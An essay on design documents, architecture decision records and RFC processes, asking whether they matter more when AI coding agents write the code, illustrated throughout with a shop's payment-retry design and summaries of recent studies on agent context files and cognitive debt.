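If costs rise by 2% with each change, keeping the code tidy pays for itself after 13 changes. If they rise by 0.5%, it takes 49. A program that will change only five times is not worth tidying at either rate. This fits a view common among those at the retreat who cared about quality, that structure matters little in short-lived projects. The calculation assumes that the extra 12% stops the decay altogether, but the instructions in the benchmark did not do that.

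Verraes describes a cheaper routine that participants thought worked well. One agent writes code and checks only that it works. Ordinary checking tools on their strictest settings then list everything suspicious. A second agent decides which warnings deserve attention, and a third fixes them one at a time. The routine needs thorough tests to show whether a clean-up has changed what the program does.

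Such a routine would probably have caught the seven pairs of branches in Opus 4.7's main function. In the shop, it would also merge the three copies of the tax calculation, including the one for refunds, and every test would still pass.

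## What do design documents do in an organisation?

An agent merging the shop's three tax calculations cannot tell from the code that refunds should work differently, so somebody must have written that down. Software organisations had several established ways to record such decisions long before coding agents existed. These differ mainly in who has to agree before work starts and what happens to the document afterwards.

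### The main forms

*Design Docs at Google*, an Industrial Empathy article by the former Google engineer Malte Ubl, describes a fairly informal kind of design document. Such a document covers the design, its alternatives, and concerns that affect every system, such as security and privacy. It also lists non-goals, which are reasonable aims the team has decided not to pursue. For the shop's payments, a non-goal might be support for a second payment company. Ubl suggests 10 to 20 pages for a larger project and one to three for a small one.

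The author first shares a draft with the few colleagues who know the problem best, then with a wider group, who comment on the text or discuss it in a meeting with senior engineers. Google used to send every design to a single mailing list, until the company grew too large for that. When the code turns out differently from the plan, the author should update the document. Ubl admits that people are bad at this and tend to write separate amendments instead, so later readers have to piece the design together. Even so, a Google engineer's first question about an unfamiliar system is often where its design document is.

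The request for comments, or RFC, comes from the engineers who built the early internet. According to one of their first notes, which Oxide's *Requests for Discussion* quotes with approval, notes should be "timely rather than polished" and can be as short as one sentence. The process later became much more formal. According to *In-Person and Remote Participation Review at IETF* (2018), an author at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, now publishes a draft with an expiry date and collects comments. An area director then takes it to a steering group, whose reviewers check it before an editor publishes it.

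Companies have adapted the idea for internal use. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Scaling Engineering Teams via RFCs* describes how engineers at Uber emailed each plan to every engineer in the company and needed approval from a few named people before starting work. As Uber grew, it split the mailing list by field, and engineers turned reviewers' recurring questions into templates. Oxide, a computer maker, discusses each document in a pull request and suggests allowing three to five business days for comments. The document is then marked as published, and later as committed once the company has built what it describes, or as abandoned if the company decides not to build it. Oxide wrote more than 500 of these documents in just under five years.

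An architecture decision record is shorter than a design document. Michael Nygard proposed the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), arguing that nobody reads or updates large documents. Each record is a text file of one or two pages, numbered in sequence and stored with the code. It has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and links to the new one. Fowler, in *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), adds that nobody should edit an accepted record. This is compatible with Ubl's advice to update design documents, because a design document describes a system, which changes, while a decision record describes what a team decided at a particular time.

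### A design document for the payment service

The shop's payment problem needs only half a page. The team might have written this before anyone asked an agent to retry payments that time out:

> **Charging cards when the payment company does not answer**
>
> *Problem.* Some calls to the payment company time out, and we then don't know whether it took the money. Customers see an error and some pay again. The web server and the payment library both retry, so one order can cause nine calls.
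>
> *Decision.* Checkout puts each payment on a queue, and a background program works through it. Two rules apply.
>
> 1. We charge an order at most once. Checkout creates a payment identifier and stores it with the order before the first attempt. Every attempt sends that identifier.
> 2. Only the queue retries. We switch off payment retries in the web server and the library, and no other code may add them.
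>
> *Rejected alternative.* We could have kept the existing retries and added the identifier. This would prevent double charges, but a customer could wait 90 seconds, and we would send up to nine calls to a company that may already be overloaded.
>
> *Consequences.* Customers see "payment pending" and get an email when the charge succeeds. The payment company deletes identifiers after 24 hours, so the queue stops retrying after 12 hours and a person checks the order. If the company declines a card, the customer can try another under a new identifier, because the declined attempt took no money.

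Both rules are specific enough to check, unlike an instruction to "handle payments reliably". A reviewer who knew nothing about lost responses could still reject the agent's retry loop, because it breaks rule 2. For rule 1, the reviewer checks that the program saves the identifier before calling the payment company. If the program saved it after the call, a crash between the two steps would lose the identifier, and the next attempt would use a new one. A tester can also replace the payment company with a stand-in that takes the money but drops its reply, then count the charges.

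The rejected alternative and the consequences help people who work on the system later. Someone who finds the queue cumbersome can see why the team rejected the simpler arrangement. If the payment company starts keeping identifiers for a month, they can also see that the 12-hour limit could be longer.

### Making the author think

Fowler thinks writing may be more valuable for clarifying thought than for the record it produces, particularly in a group, because it brings disagreements into the open. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that at Uber, writing up a plan that everybody had supposedly agreed on often led someone to say they had meant something else.

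Small experiments give this some support. Van Heesch (2012), in *Architecture Decisions*, compared four groups of senior software engineering students. Those who documented their decisions in a structured way explored and weighed the options more systematically. De Jong, Van Der Werf and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, studied ten experienced architects and gave some of them a method for recording their reasons as they designed. Those who used it produced better designs than the others, and better-written reasons went with better designs. The link between well-written reasons and good designs is weak evidence that writing improves design, since good designers may simply explain themselves well. The comparison between architects with and without the method is more relevant, though ten people is a very small sample.

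The benefit of a design document probably depends on writing it before the decision is final. Tang, Bex and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Software Design Reasoning*, point out that designers can decide by instinct and supply the reasons afterwards. In their experiment, they gave six of twelve student teams and two of five professional teams cards that reminded them to reason about their design. The teams with cards reasoned more, although they did not have to write a document. A template may have the same effect by making the author fill in a heading, such as "rejected alternative", that they would otherwise have skipped. The author would lose that benefit if someone else filled it in, which may be why the architects in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) let AI draft decision records but insisted on judging the reasons themselves.

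### Finding a bad design while it is cheap to change

Ubl says the main value of a design review is that problems come up early, when changes are still relatively cheap. The belief that early fixes cost less is one of the oldest in software engineering. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for it to a 1981 book and related work, which showed the cost of a fix in large projects rising about a hundredfold before delivery. The paper then tested the belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their time by the minute. For each stage, it divided the time a team spent finding and fixing faults by the number of faults the team removed.

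| When the team removed a design fault | Median time per fault | Slowest tenth took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | 11 min | 37 min |
| Code review | 10 min | 40 min |
| Integration test | 17 min | 75 min |
| System test | 13 min | 40 min |
| Acceptance test with users | 14 min | 44 min |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and none was close to a hundredfold rise. This evidence suggests that a design review saves little time on an ordinary design fault.

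The data stop before delivery, so the result leaves out the faults that matter most. A double charge, for example, becomes expensive when real customers pay twice and the shop has to find and refund them. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days. All had reviews at every stage, and they removed 44% of their faults before coding. A fault that takes a quarter of an hour to fix is more likely to be a slip within a design than a wrong choice of parts. The document therefore saves the shop most if it prevents a fault that code review and testing would both have missed, or a decision that would be hard to reverse after release.

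### Getting agreement across teams

Rule 2 of the payment document affects the people who run the web server and those who maintain the payment library. A pull request that changes one function might never reach them, but a document sent to all three teams would. The Pragmatic Engineer describes a similar case at Uber, where a team in the United States planned a feature without considering other parts of the world and a team in India pointed out the gaps.

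People don't always read the documents they are sent, so some organisations require a response. Uber's approvers had to confirm in writing. For a major change to the programming language Rust, every member of the responsible team must sign off before a final ten-day comment period, and many of them first read the proposal in full when asked to sign off. After the proposal is accepted, according to Rust Forge's *RFC Merge Procedure*, someone opens a public list of the steps still needed to build the change.

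The evidence that this improves agreement is testimony from people who use such a process and mostly like it. Runde and Keeling, for example, adopted decision records on an IBM product after the team had made many architectural decisions "in a vacuum". Their account shows why a team might want such a process, but they do not compare their team with a similar one that went without it.

### Keeping the reasons

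Nygard argues for decision records because a newcomer who doesn't know the reasons for an old decision can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. Accepting too many such decisions makes the team afraid to change anything, and changing the wrong one may break something that nobody has tested. His evidence was that all of the six to ten developers who had worked on projects with such records said they appreciated the context.

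Other records might preserve the reasons, as Linux's mailing lists did, but perhaps only in part. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) examined the surviving records of 63 open-source commits, including messages and discussions. The records gave the goal of the change for 61 commits and the need for it for 34, but mentioned alternatives for only nine and constraints for none. For the payment service, such records would probably show that the team had added a queue to cope with timeouts, but not why it had not just kept its existing retries. Meeting minutes may also omit this reasoning. *Changing our view on design evaluation meetings methodology* found that participants in software reviews usually questioned the proposed option, suggested others and judged them by some criterion, but that the minutes did not really reflect these discussions.

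Experimental evidence suggests that recording the reasons for design decisions helps later readers. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 Master's students revisited design decisions after the requirements changed. Those with documented reasons made better decisions and worked no less efficiently. Some recorded reasons are more useful than others. *The value of design rationale information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with 75 Master's students, which found that a document limited to the items readers needed at least half the time would be about half as long as a full one. All these experiments used students on set tasks and could not show whether a working team would still have an accurate document two years later.

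Many teams stop writing design documents such as decision records. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a study of more than 900 GitHub repositories with decision records, which found that about half had fewer than five. The researchers took this as a sign that teams often give up after a trial, although some small projects may have had fewer than five decisions worth recording. Where the practice lasted, several people usually shared the work.

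### Documents or prototypes?

In *Design docs considered harmful*, Lucas da Costa argues that long design documents require a team to make the most decisions when it knows the least. A review can take one or two weeks, during which nobody writes the code that would show which parts of the problem are hard. Once coding starts, the team diverges from the document and does not update it. Da Costa suspects that the document's real purpose was to get approval and to give people something to point to if the project failed. He thinks internet standards need detailed documents because strangers have to build compatible systems from them, whereas most companies have a few engineers who could talk to each other.

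He recommends spending two days on a rough version and then writing down what you learn from it. Some engineers go further and build the design as a draft pull request that they never intend to merge. They show it to colleagues early, throw it away, and submit the work again in small, clean pieces, with a link to the draft as a record of the idea. This takes discipline, because a manager who sees a working prototype may want to release it.

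Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, report an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, that compared prototyping with writing specifications. Seven student teams had ten weeks to build the same program for estimating software costs. Four had to write specifications of the requirements and the design, and three had to build and try out a prototype by the halfway point. The experimenters then rated the products from 0 to 10.

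| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Rating for robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Rating for functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Rating for ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Rating for ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |

The prototyping teams matched the specifying teams' total score in 44% fewer hours, which supports da Costa. But the specifying teams produced more coherent designs that were easier to integrate, and did better on robustness, which includes protection against crashes and lost data. The double charge is closer to a robustness problem than a usability problem. The prototyping teams had more programming experience (an average of 53 months against 36), and most of the program was user interface, which suits prototyping. Two later teams at Aalborg University mixed the approaches and scored higher on all four ratings,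 but they also spent more hours, had better tools and helped design the experiment, so the mixture may not explain their lead.

The makers of the database RavenDB accept much of da Costa's description of what happens to design documents but still defend them. *On the role of design documents* looks back at a 2015 plan of more than 20 pages for a new version that took almost three years to build. The team implemented almost nothing as planned, because it found better methods or cut features to finish on time. The design document for a later search feature had a section on the difficult problem of deletions, which the team dropped when another part of the design made deletion simple. But the document had laid out the problem and the options, and one idea from the 2015 plan became a feature about ten years later. The same team spent more than six months on a major speed improvement with no formal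 design document, because it knew the goal and could measure its progress.

RavenDB's experience suggests that a team should not judge a design document by how closely the code follows it. The document can help the team explore a problem even if they then build something else, and the rejected options may be useful later. Da Costa would probably accept a short document of this kind. He wants a page that states the problem, the boundaries between parts and the decisions that are hard to reverse, which is close to what the payment document contains. Much of the dispute is therefore over how long the document should be and whether to write it before or after trying something out.

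A wrong design is visible in the code only to a reader who knows what to look for, so he goes too far in saying that code review can serve as the design review. The agent's retry loop ran, passed its test and looked sound. A prototype would have done the same unless somebody had thought to test what happens when the payment company's response is lost. A prototype can show that an approach works, but it doesn't record for the next engineer which approaches the team rejected, or that no other code may retry a payment. Customer support staff, who will have to explain "payment pending", are also unlikely to read a prototype.

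A prototype is better than a design document for finding out facts about the world. The payment company's manual may be wrong about how long the company remembers an identifier, and an engineer could find out by sending the same one on two consecutive days. To combine the two, Parnas and Paul Clements recommended that designers, who inevitably learn as they go, write the document as if they had understood the problem from the start and rewrite it as their understanding improves. *Debunking the Myth that Upfront Requirements are Infeasible for Scientific Computing Software* (2019) applies this advice to scientific programs by starting with the requirements, moving on to code, and then refining the requirements. The shop's team could likewise spend two days testing the payment company's service before settling on 12 hours as the limit for its queue.

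## Do design documents matter more when AI writes the code?

The payment document would be useful even if people wrote all of the shop's code. Whether it is more useful when an agent writes the code depends on what a team loses when no person has worked out the code.

When AI writes the code, a puzzled reviewer has no author to question. In the seventh proposition of their theory, Agarwal and colleagues expect reviews of code with no such author to be slower and more draining, and to catch fewer faults however hard the reviewers try, because people judge code against what somebody intended. For example, more hours of reading the shop's code would not reveal that its refund rule is meant to return what the customer paid.

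A team that relies on agents also loses memory, because an agent remembers nothing about the project between sessions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes an agent as a newcomer at the start of every session. Nygard argued for decision records because newcomers need them, so his argument applies to every session. A team that hires one engineer a year has to explain its payment rules about once a year. If the same team starts 30 agent sessions a day, it has to supply the rules about 7,500 times in a working year, which is practical only if they are in a file.

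Agents are also less likely than engineers to stop and ask. An O'Reilly essay on specifications for agents notes that slow human work used to expose vague requirements. An engineer who reached the case of a declined card would ask a colleague what should happen. An agent can turn the same vague request into a plausible system before anyone has agreed what it should do. A team can instruct its agents to ask questions first, but then somebody has to know the answers, and writing them down takes little more effort.

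### Intent debt

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, includes these missing reasons in a wider model of software health. She divides a system into people's goals for it, the code, and the team's shared understanding, and argues that each can build up a different kind of debt.

| Debt | Where it builds up | What it limits | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | How easily people can change the system | Three layers of the program all retry payments |
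| Cognitive | People | How well the team can reason about a change | Nobody can say how many calls one order may cause |
| Intent | Documents, tests and other records | Whether the system keeps doing what people meant | Nobody wrote down that only the queue may retry |

Each debt can add to the others. A team with no record of its goals struggles to understand the system accurately. If it doesn't understand the system, it makes poor changes to the code and cannot write down the goals. Documents cannot fully make up for a lack of understanding, because somebody has to understand the system to write them.

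Storey thinks AI is changing the balance between the debts. Agents can tidy code and write tests, which reduces technical debt, but they also produce code faster than a team can understand it or record the reasons for it. People used to express some of their intentions through the names and structure they chose for the code. An agent may name a function `charge_once` even though nobody asked for that guarantee and the function doesn't provide it. Teams can clean up messy code years later, but reasons are hard to recover unless the team records them when it makes the decision.

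Storey's main example is a student team that could no longer make simple changes by the eighth week of a course. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain certain design decisions, and they had not written the reasons down. One team cannot show how common the problem is, and Storey does not propose a unit for measuring intent debt. She lists signs of it, such as agents that need constant clarification or that solve the wrong problem correctly.

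She also reports that some practitioners see little point in recording intent because they think a team can reconstruct whatever it needs. The study of 63 open-source commits is evidence against this view, since the surviving records contained no mention of constraints.

### Two checks in place of an open question

Suppose an agent writes the code that puts each payment on the queue. Without the payment document, a reviewer has to think of everything that might go wrong, such as lost answers, crashes, declined cards and other code that retries, and has no way to know when the list is complete. With the document, the reviewer can start with two checks:

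1. Does checkout store an identifier before the first attempt, and does every attempt send it?
2. Does any code outside the queue retry a payment?

A reviewer can answer both by searching the code, and the same half page will serve for every later change to payments.

The checks can also make a reviewer too confident. Here is the agent's code:

```python
def checkout(order):
    order.payment_id = new_id()
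    order.save()
    payment_queue.add(order, order.payment_id)
```

`checkout` creates the identifier, stores it and passes it to the queue, which sends it with every attempt. Nothing else retries, so the code passes both checks. But if a customer presses "Pay" twice, `checkout` runs twice and creates two identifiers, and the payment company sees two separate purchases. The code should create an identifier only if the order has none, and should prevent two simultaneous presses from each creating one.

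Rule 1 begins "We charge an order at most once", so the document covers this fault. But the reviewer has to treat that sentence as a goal and look for ways to violate it, which requires some of the design knowledge that the checks were supposed to replace.

Agarwal and colleagues leave their proposition for others to test. Researchers could give reviewers the same agent-written changes with and without a half-page design document. The changes would include both faults that the document's rules catch and faults they miss, like the double press. The faults they miss would show whether a checklist makes reviewers stop looking for other problems.

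### Naur's objection

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, gave a general reason to expect such gaps. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

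Naur thought this knowledge exceeds any documentation in three respects. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside it, justify why each part is as it is, and see how best to fit in a new demand. That last ability depends on noticing how the demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that no list of criteria can capture that resemblance, just as none can capture the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. In the shop, a double press and a lost response look different, but a programmer with the theory recognises both as ways to charge an order twice.

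His best evidence is the story of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on another machine. Group A gave group B the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Even so, several of group B's major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

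Group B was in much the same position as a coding agent with good documentation. It was capable and motivated, but it proposed changes that would have worked while degrading the design, as the agents in *SlopCodeBench* did. Group A was reviewing the design and needed the theory to do it well. The case suggests that design documents do not replace reviewers who know the system.

Naur went further and claimed that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. He thought that if the original team has gone, the new one should usually discard the code and solve the problem afresh. Miller calls the underlying claim Naur's "incommunicability thesis" and notes that it has won less praise than the rest of Naur's view. Invent with Python (2025), a programming site, argues in reply that documents are inadequate because organisations neglect them once the software works, and that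 good ones could prepare a new programmer without a mentor.

The compiler story shows only that one set of documents was not enough for one group, so it does not settle the dispute. The experiment in which students with documented reasons made better decisions shows that documents do convey some of the knowledge. Even if Naur is right, documents can record prohibitions, rejected options and outside facts, such as the payment company deleting identifiers after 24 hours. Even a highly skilled newcomer could not work these out from the code.

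### Do agents do better with written guidance?

Most experiments on documentation for agents concern context files, because agents load them automatically. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on real programming tasks, 300 from popular Python projects without context files and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. The agents worked with no context file, with an AI-generated one, or, where available, with the developers' own. A task counted as solved if the resulting code passed all the tests.

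| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | *p*-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 300, popular projects | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| AI-generated | 138, lesser-known projects | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although agents did significantly better with developers' files than with AI-generated ones (*p* = 0.038). The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to write only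 instructions that agents could not get from the project itself.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With only 17 tasks, the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point difference. The files did help in one narrow case, a project whose file warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude ran the suite less often there and finished about 24% sooner.

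Khatri also examined the attempts that nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents had lacked engineering skill, and that no fact from a context file would have helped. In one of them, the program needed to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent had it wait for a failure and then retry. Khatri classes this as a poor choice of pattern, but design documents record such choices. If somebody had decided on early renewal and written it down, the agent would probably have followed the instruction, judging by how reliably agents adopted uv.

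Both experiments measured whether the code passed tests, which is a poor measure of whether a design document does its job. The agent's unsafe retry loop passed its test, so a rule against it could not have raised the success rate. There is less research on whether agents follow a design. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which a language model's code matched the intended architecture better when the model had an architecture document. They also cite one that found prohibitions to be the most helpful rules, and another in which agents followed instructions less well as a session went on. Rule 2 of the payment document is a prohibition, so it is a promising kind of rule to give an agent.

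### What agents read, and whether it is true

A design document can only help an agent that reads it. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) extracted all 3,033 visible uses of documentation from 557 real coding sessions. Agents read documents slightly more often than they wrote or edited them.

| Kind of document | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| Instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md | 35.4% |
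| Agents' own plans and working notes | 25.1% |
| Classical technical documentation | 10.6% |
| Other, such as task descriptions and settings | 28.9% |

Architecture documents and decision records, which belong to the classical group, accounted for 4.0% of uses. The logs omit instruction files that a tool loads automatically at the start of a session, so agents see those files more often than the logs show. The figures do not show that agents ignore design documents, because Gao and Chen did not count how many of the projects had any. The shop would do better to put the two payment rules, or at least a link to them, in the context file than to rely on an agent finding the full document.

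Gao and Chen saw no case in which an agent explicitly checked its code against a document, though the model could have done so in its reasoning, which the logs do not record. In the pull requests they examined where agents changed code and documentation at different times, the code came first in 82.5% of cases. A document that an agent derives from its code will agree with the code, including its faults. For example, an agent that accurately described the refund function would write that refunds use the current tax rate, and a reviewer who checked the code against that description would find nothing wrong.

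Context files are a natural place for design rules, but few of them cover security or performance. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 context files and found that 75.9% gave instructions for testing and 68.1% described the architecture, while only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% performance. The files were hard to read and grew through frequent small additions, with few deletions.

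Ghimire and Damian checked whether the architecture described in such files matches the code. They extracted two kinds of claim from 3,602 files in 3,346 open-source projects. A path claim names a folder or file, and a dependency rule forbids one part of a program from using another. They estimate that 2.2% of the 41,090 path claims were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which are introductions written for people.

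The rules were less reliable. Of 184 dependency rules that a program could check, 33 (18%) were already broken when somebody wrote them, usually by older code, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Ghimire and Damian think the rules often describe the architecture a team wants. The shop would have the same problem if it wrote "only the queue retries" while the web server was still retrying, because an agent could copy the web server's code instead of following the rule. A note such as "the web server still breaks this rule, so do not copy it" would remove the conflict until the team fixed the code.

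New violations were rare. Among 7,480 later commits that could have broken a rule, 0.29% of the agent-assisted ones did, compared with 0.16% of the others. With only 14 violations in all, the difference was not statistically significant.

### Keeping the documents and regenerating the code

If agents can write code cheaply from a description, a team could maintain only the description. *Design Docs Are All You Need* (2026) describes SMART, a library that estimates how fast machine-learning systems will run on given hardware. Its main repository contains 50 design documents, about 9,000 lines, and almost no code. For each new version, one agent works through the documents in dependency order and assigns each to a coding agent, which receives only the information it needs. A full rebuild takes 1.5 to 3 hours and costs about $100. The engineers change the library by editing the documents.

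Their argument concerns technical debt. Let *S* be the new specification, *C* the existing code, and *G* whoever or whatever writes the program. They define the debt as

*D* = ‖*G*(*S*, *C*) − *G*(*S*)‖

If a team rebuilds a program from scratch every time, the distance between its code and a program built from the specification alone is zero by definition. But that distance doesn't measure the quality of the fresh build. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* also started from scratch, and their programs were harder to follow than human ones. Rebuilding stops decay from accumulating, but each new build can again divide the program into parts poorly.

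The SMART engineers found that rules alone left too much open, so they added worked examples with exact intermediate values. The payment document could have one too:

> Order 1001 costs €100. Checkout creates identifier P1, stores it, then sends it with the first payment attempt. The payment company takes €100, but its answer gets lost. Checkout tries again with P1, and the company returns the first result, so the customer pays only once. If the customer presses "Pay" again, checkout finds P1 and does not create another identifier.

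An example like this is also a partial answer to Naur. He pointed out that knowing Newton's laws includes seeing how they apply to pendulums and planets and recognising similar cases. People often learn to do this from examples, and a reader who has seen two ways a double charge can happen can more easily recognise another.

The rebuilt library matched models that the engineers had checked by hand, to within rounding error. This is good evidence that documents can serve as the source for a numerical library whose answers people can check independently. But the engineers do not report how often rebuilds failed, how long the documents took to write, or how the method compares with ordinary patching. A payment service would be harder to regenerate, because each new version must handle orders that the previous one left half-finished, and other systems may depend on behaviour that nobody documented.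 Engineers using this method apply their design skill when they write and review the documents. SMART's engineers, for example, had to choose a few stable concepts around which to organise the library.

### Can AI write the documents too?

An agent can draft a design document in minutes, so the extra documentation would take almost no work. For Refactoring English's *Which Design Doc Did a Human Write?*, a developer produced three design documents for a planned web app for sharing family photos. He spent 16 hours writing one by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 write the other two from an outline and a chapter of advice. Just under half of the readers he surveyed identified his version, and one in four was sure that an AI had written it.

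The important difference was in the content. His hardest problem was protecting families' privacy while keeping the app easy to use, so he wrote long sections on possible threats. The AI versions had generic lists of good practice for web apps, and GPT-5.4's section on rejected alternatives was just a longer version of the non-goals. The comparison was not entirely fair, because he was judging his own work and the models had not been given his concerns. A better prompt might have closed some of the gap, but he would have needed to know the hard problems before writing it, and he may have discovered some of them during the 16 hours.

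*A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) evaluates an AI agent that drafts architecture documents in a large industrial organisation. The agent works from templates, a catalogue of the system's parts and a folder of background material. It marks gaps instead of filling them with plausible text, and a person must approve every draft. The paper scores 45 documents for completeness, consistency, traceability to requirements and how easily machines can process them. In 13 cases the agent had regenerated an existing human-written document, so the two versions could be compared directly.

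Scores rose by a median of 19 points across the 13 pairs. Their standard deviation fell from 19.2 to 3.8, so quality depended much less on the author. The new templates and richer background material may explain much of the gain, and the lead researcher had built the system he was evaluating. The scores also did not measure whether the design was sound. Eleven of the 13 practitioners interviewed rejected AI-written documents that no person had reviewed, and one warned that polished drafts might tempt reviewers to skip review. Design documents, like code, can therefore look sound when they are not.

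Rejected alternatives need particular care. The templates require at least one for every decision, with the reason for rejecting it, and an agent can easily supply a sensible one that the team never considered. A later reader would assume the team had considered it. If the shop's record falsely claimed that the team had tested and rejected a second payment company, people might never consider that option again.

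Some researchers therefore have the AI ask the questions. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) presents a system that challenges engineers' assumptions before coding starts and helps them turn their answers into decision records. These records matched real ones fairly well, but a language model did the scoring.

*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes a tool that uses AI to look for gaps and outdated records while people write the explanations. Storey built the tool and tried it on its own development. In one evening of AI-assisted work, she made more than 20 commits and recorded none of her decisions. The AI then reviewed the changes. Its top finding was a decision that contradicted an existing decision record, so a new colleague would have read the opposite of what the code did. It then prompted her to explain what she had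 decided, why, and what else she had considered. She found answering tedious, but the answers were useful when she returned to the project weeks later. She has not yet tested whether such explanations help teams more than AI-written ones.

### How much to write down

Longer documents for agents add little to the computing bill. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, a task with Claude Code cost $1.15 without a context file and $1.30 with the developers' file. At 100 tasks a week, the file adds $15. That equals nine minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so the file pays for itself if it saves reviewers more than that each week.

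The larger burden is the time people spend getting the text right. The O'Reilly writer points out that a specification itself needs review, since it may contradict itself, omit partial failures, or precisely describe something its author didn't mean. When an agent follows a flawed specification, the code looks coherent and may pass every check, so the team finds the mistake late and has to undo both the code and the reasoning behind it. Somebody has to read a 30-page specification as critically as they would read the code, so a team short of good reviewers may only have moved its backlog from code to specifications.

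Too much text can also confuse the agent. If the context contains an old plan, a replaced design and the current code, the agent may try to follow all of them. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents required to plan before writing any code did not pass a larger share of stages. Storey writes in *Cognitive debt* that documents protect a team's understanding only if people actively use and update them.

The O'Reilly writer recommends different amounts of specification for different work. A small task may need only a goal, a few examples and a way to tell when it is finished. Exploratory work needs boundaries more than detailed outcomes, because detail would rule out options too early. When several agents pass work to one another, each handover needs a precise contract, or one agent's misunderstanding will carry over to the next. Routine work with predictable results is worth specifying in detail, preferably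 as automated tests. Ghimire and Damian found that a program could check about half of the dependency rules they collected (176 of 357), so a team could automate many of these checks instead of relying on reviewers to remember the rules.

He also thinks a design document should shrink once the code exists. After the shop builds its queue, the team could delete any description of how the queue works, because the code is a better source. It could replace the worked example with tests that simulate losing the payment company's answer or pressing "Pay" twice, and then count the charges. The two rules, the rejected alternative and the 24-hour limit should stay, because an engineer or agent couldn't learn the reasons for the design from the code alone.

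## What happens when engineers stop practising design?

Engineers who leave design and coding to agents can lose their understanding of their own system, their general design skill, or both. Suppose the engineer who built the shop's payment queue spends six months approving agents' changes to it. She can no longer say which parts of the program retry a payment, so she doesn't know where to look for trouble when the next change arrives. She still knows that a retried charge must be safe to repeat, and after a day or two of reading she can review payment code properly again. A colleague who joined last year has only approved agents' code and never learned that rule, so he could read the whole codebase and still approve the unsafe retry loop.

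The engineer has cognitive debt. Oertel and colleagues quote a working definition of it as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding they need for present or future work. The size of the debt therefore depends on the work to come, and a team has no cognitive debt on a program it will throw away next week. Her colleague, by contrast, lacks general skill, which he would lack in any codebase. An experienced engineer might also lose skill through disuse, but most of the evidence concerns people who never learned something rather than people who forgot it.

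### How shallow reviews could produce worse reviewers

Agarwal and colleagues' theory, built from practitioners' writing, includes a loop in which skimming code during review weakens reviewers' understanding and skill, which leads to more skimming. Reading a change closely is practice, so overloaded reviewers who skim learn less from each review. Reviewing skill also depends on coding skill, which suffers when people code less and get less detailed comments on the code they do write. When a team skims code whose reasons nobody recorded, it also lacks a working understanding of its system, so its later reviews are worse. Weaker reviewers need longer to find the same faults, which gives them another reason to skim.

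Verraes expects reviewers to leave the details to tools and concentrate on intent and architecture. Practitioners believe that reviewers who work this way build up cognitive debt even when they pay close attention, because they never learn how the code behaves. In the shop, they would know that only the queue may retry a payment, but they might miss that the queue's code creates a new identifier after every restart.

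A loop like this can level off. If a 10% fall in skill makes reviews shallow enough to cause another 5% fall, which then causes another 2.5%, and so on, the total loss approaches 20%. If each fall is as large as the one before, skill keeps declining. Agarwal and colleagues propose the direction of each effect but not its size, so a team cannot tell from the theory which outcome to expect.

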